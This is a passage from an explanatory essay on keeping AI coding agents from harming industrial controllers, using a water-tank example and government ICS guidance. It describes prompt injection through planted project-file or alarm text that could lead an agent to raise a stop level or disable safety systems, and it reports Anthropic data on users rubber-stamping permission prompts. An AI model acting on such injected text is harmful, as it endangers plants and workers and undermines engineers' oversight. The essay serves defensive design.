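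NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) recommends passwords, write protection and a list of the workstations allowed to connect to the controller. The list identifies only the computer, so an agent running on an approved workstation would pass the check. The NSA and its partners also advise plants to raise an alert when someone writes to a controller outside a planned change window or without a matching work order. Such alerts are more useful if the agent is kept off the control network, because even one connection attempt from its computer then deserves investigation.

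A read-only account may be a good compromise when an agent has to diagnose a fault, but the controller or a gateway in front of it should enforce the restriction, not the agent's own connector. Some equipment allows finer control, and CISA describes permissions for individual data points within a PLC. An engineer could let the agent read a tank's level and pump status but nothing else.

Read-only access still gives the agent more data to leak and can bring in more untrusted content, such as alarm descriptions. A diagnosis based on a false description could lead an engineer to make a harmful change by hand. If a recent copy of the readings is enough for the task, the agent doesn't need an account on the controller.

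### Mode switches and safety systems

Some controllers have a physical switch that determines whether anyone can change their program remotely. The FBI and its partners advise plants to keep it in the run position and move it only for a download. They also advise engineers to check the project before switching back, because the run position locks in whatever program is on the controller, including the altered tank program with the 97 if someone has just downloaded it.

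An injected agent can't turn a physical key, so the switch is a strong barrier. But operators usually need to change set points while a plant is running, so the run position probably won't block every value that arrives from a SCADA screen. An agent with SCADA access might still raise the tank's stop level if the program exposes it as a set point. For controllers with a software switch, the agencies recommend using the programming protection in the configuration software. That protection is weaker if an agent can obtain the password or use a session in which someone has already entered it.

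A switch also helps only when it is in the right position. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes a 2017 attack in which intruders installed malware on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The malware depended on the controllers' key switches being in program mode, and they were in that mode during normal operation. Bugs in the malware caused several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant shut down safely. The attack involved no AI, but it shows how a routine lapse can disable a physical safeguard. The FBI recommends regular audits of the keys and an alarm on operators' screens whenever a safety controller is in program mode.

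The same notice advises plants to keep safety instrumented systems on isolated networks and never to connect those systems' engineering workstations to any other network. An agent that uses a hosted model could not run on such a workstation. An agent that uses a local model could, but a prompt injection might make it disable the system meant to limit the damage from its other mistakes. In the tank example, the separate high-level switch can stop the overflow only if the agent that wrote the fill program could not change the switch's threshold.

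### Official guidance

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners covers AI in operational technology generally. The table applies four of its recommendations to the tank, and the right-hand column is an interpretation.

| Recommendation | At the tank |
|---|---|
| Push data out of the control network for the AI system to use | The plant exports the level history and current program on a schedule, and the agent never queries the PLC |
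| Avoid persistent inbound access | No permanent connection leads from the agent's computer to the control network |
| Keep a human in the loop | An engineer reviews and performs each download |
| Give the AI its own identity in logs | The agent submits changes under its own name, not the engineer's |

The last recommendation, giving the agent a separate identity, matters most after something has gone wrong, because it distinguishes the agent's commands from the engineer's in the log. If the agent uses an engineer's login, the log will list the engineer as the source of a command that planted text caused.

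The agencies advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They do not forbid AI from updating control logic, but where it does, they advise adding safety thresholds, alternative sensor readings and points for human intervention. They are stricter about safety decisions, concluding that large language models "almost certainly should not be used" for them.

The April 2026 guide covers zero trust, an approach in which a system checks each access request instead of trusting whoever is already inside the network. Its access advice is not specific to coding agents, but much of it applies to them. CISA and its partners advise against directly connecting office and plant login systems, so an agent's office account should have no rights on the control network. They also recommend multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, for changes to the logic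 of critical systems. Existing plants often use physical presence as the second factor. This suits the purpose well because an agent may be able to read a code from an engineer's email but cannot be physically present.

CISA describes its guide as aligned with the ISA/IEC 62443 series of security standards, but only in general terms, without listing the requirements that each measure satisfies. According to security vendor Nozomi Networks' post *Zero Trust in OT*, the International Society of Automation published a paper in August 2024 that maps zero-trust goals to the standards. The principle that equipment should communicate only along approved paths supports keeping an agent's computer off the control network. A plant that must comply with the series would still have to check its download process against the standards themselves.

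CISA's guidance is voluntary and does not compare plants that follow it with plants that don't. The attacks on exposed PLCs indirectly support the network measures, because the intruders needed a connection to the controllers, but they do not show how often an agent would misuse a password.

### Testing and commissioning

An agent needs a runtime, the software that executes a control program, to write good control code, but the runtime doesn't have to be on the production PLC. CISA recommends that plants start on infrastructure built for testing and later move to more realistic equipment outside production. It notes that virtualized controllers can speed up testing when nobody needs to model the physical effects.

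The pump's 4-second stopping time matters at the tank, but a simulator will reproduce it only if someone has measured it and entered the figure. A spare PLC on an isolated bench can reveal timing and communication faults that a virtual one misses, but it still has no real pump or water. The bench should have its own passwords, or an agent could take a credential from the test and use it in the plant. Engineers should also treat the bench hardware as expendable, because an AI-assisted session permanently disabled a real PLC in a September 2026 test by the security company Forescout.

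Commissioning is a stronger objection, because engineers adjust timers, limits and control settings while they watch the machine, and sending every small adjustment through a formal review could add days. In many cases the engineer can keep the live session while the agent reads exported measurements and suggests new values for the engineer to enter. This is slower than giving the agent direct access, but the engineer is already at the machine and sees the effect of each change.

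A plant that gives an agent live access can limit how long the access lasts. CISA describes just-in-time access, in which a system grants privileges only when someone needs them and withdraws them after a short period. Operators often use it for remote support by equipment vendors. The time limit prevents an agent from acting overnight through a forgotten session. It does little against planted text, which can sit in a project file until the agent reads it during the permitted period, and even one hour of access a week might be enough for the agent to do damage.

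The limits on what the agent can change therefore matter more than the time limit. A gateway outside the agent's control could accept writes only to a few named settings and reject values outside fixed ranges. For the tank, it might let the agent adjust the start level between 15 and 30 percent (illustrative numbers) but never change the stop level. The engineer could also start the session with a fresh agent that has not read any contractor documents, and stay within reach of the emergency stop. The agent might still read a misleading tag description, but with these precautions, planted text could do much less harm.

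In an emergency, such as when the tank is about to overflow, an engineer should not have to wait for two signatures. CISA treats emergency access as essential and describes break-glass accounts, which give people immediate access under strict auditing. The agent does not need such an account, and engineers should not use one on a computer where an agent is running.

### Approval fatigue

It would be simpler to let the agent hold the credentials and have a person approve each action, but approval prompts slow the work down, and people stop reading them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That alone isn't proof of carelessness, since most commands are presumably safe, but an experiment the company commissioned provides stronger evidence.

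A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89 percent) of the same commands.

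Combining the testers with the classifier would have added little, because the testers caught only 6 commands that the classifier missed. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent. Willison agrees that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behavior, but points out that the classifier still misses 11 percent.

Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. An engineer who can see the pump may take a prompt more seriously than someone in a paid study. However, a plant that relies on prompts would need its engineers to do far better than 13.6 percent, and no comparable measurement exists for control engineering. Many users also remove the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

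People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This difference suggests that they read the plans, but some plan rejections presumably concern design rather than safety, so the rates do not measure how much better people are at spotting danger in a plan.

Separating development from live control has an advantage over requiring an engineer to approve each action. The agent may take hundreds of small steps on the development computer, and an automatic classifier can screen them because a mistake there cannot start a pump. The engineer can then focus on the one decision that affects the plant. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

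Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. A plant that isolates its agent would likewise have to maintain a simulator, a transfer procedure and a second workstation. That may be a modest addition for a large refinery with a management-of-change process. A small water utility with one engineer and one laptop would find it much harder, and may do better to let the agent write code on an office computer and keep the laptop free of agents.

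Separation could also recreate the approval fatigue it is meant to avoid. If an agent produces twenty changes a day, the engineer approving them may start to sign without reading. Combining the changes into one download means fewer decisions but can hide a changed stop level, so software should list every changed safety limit separately.
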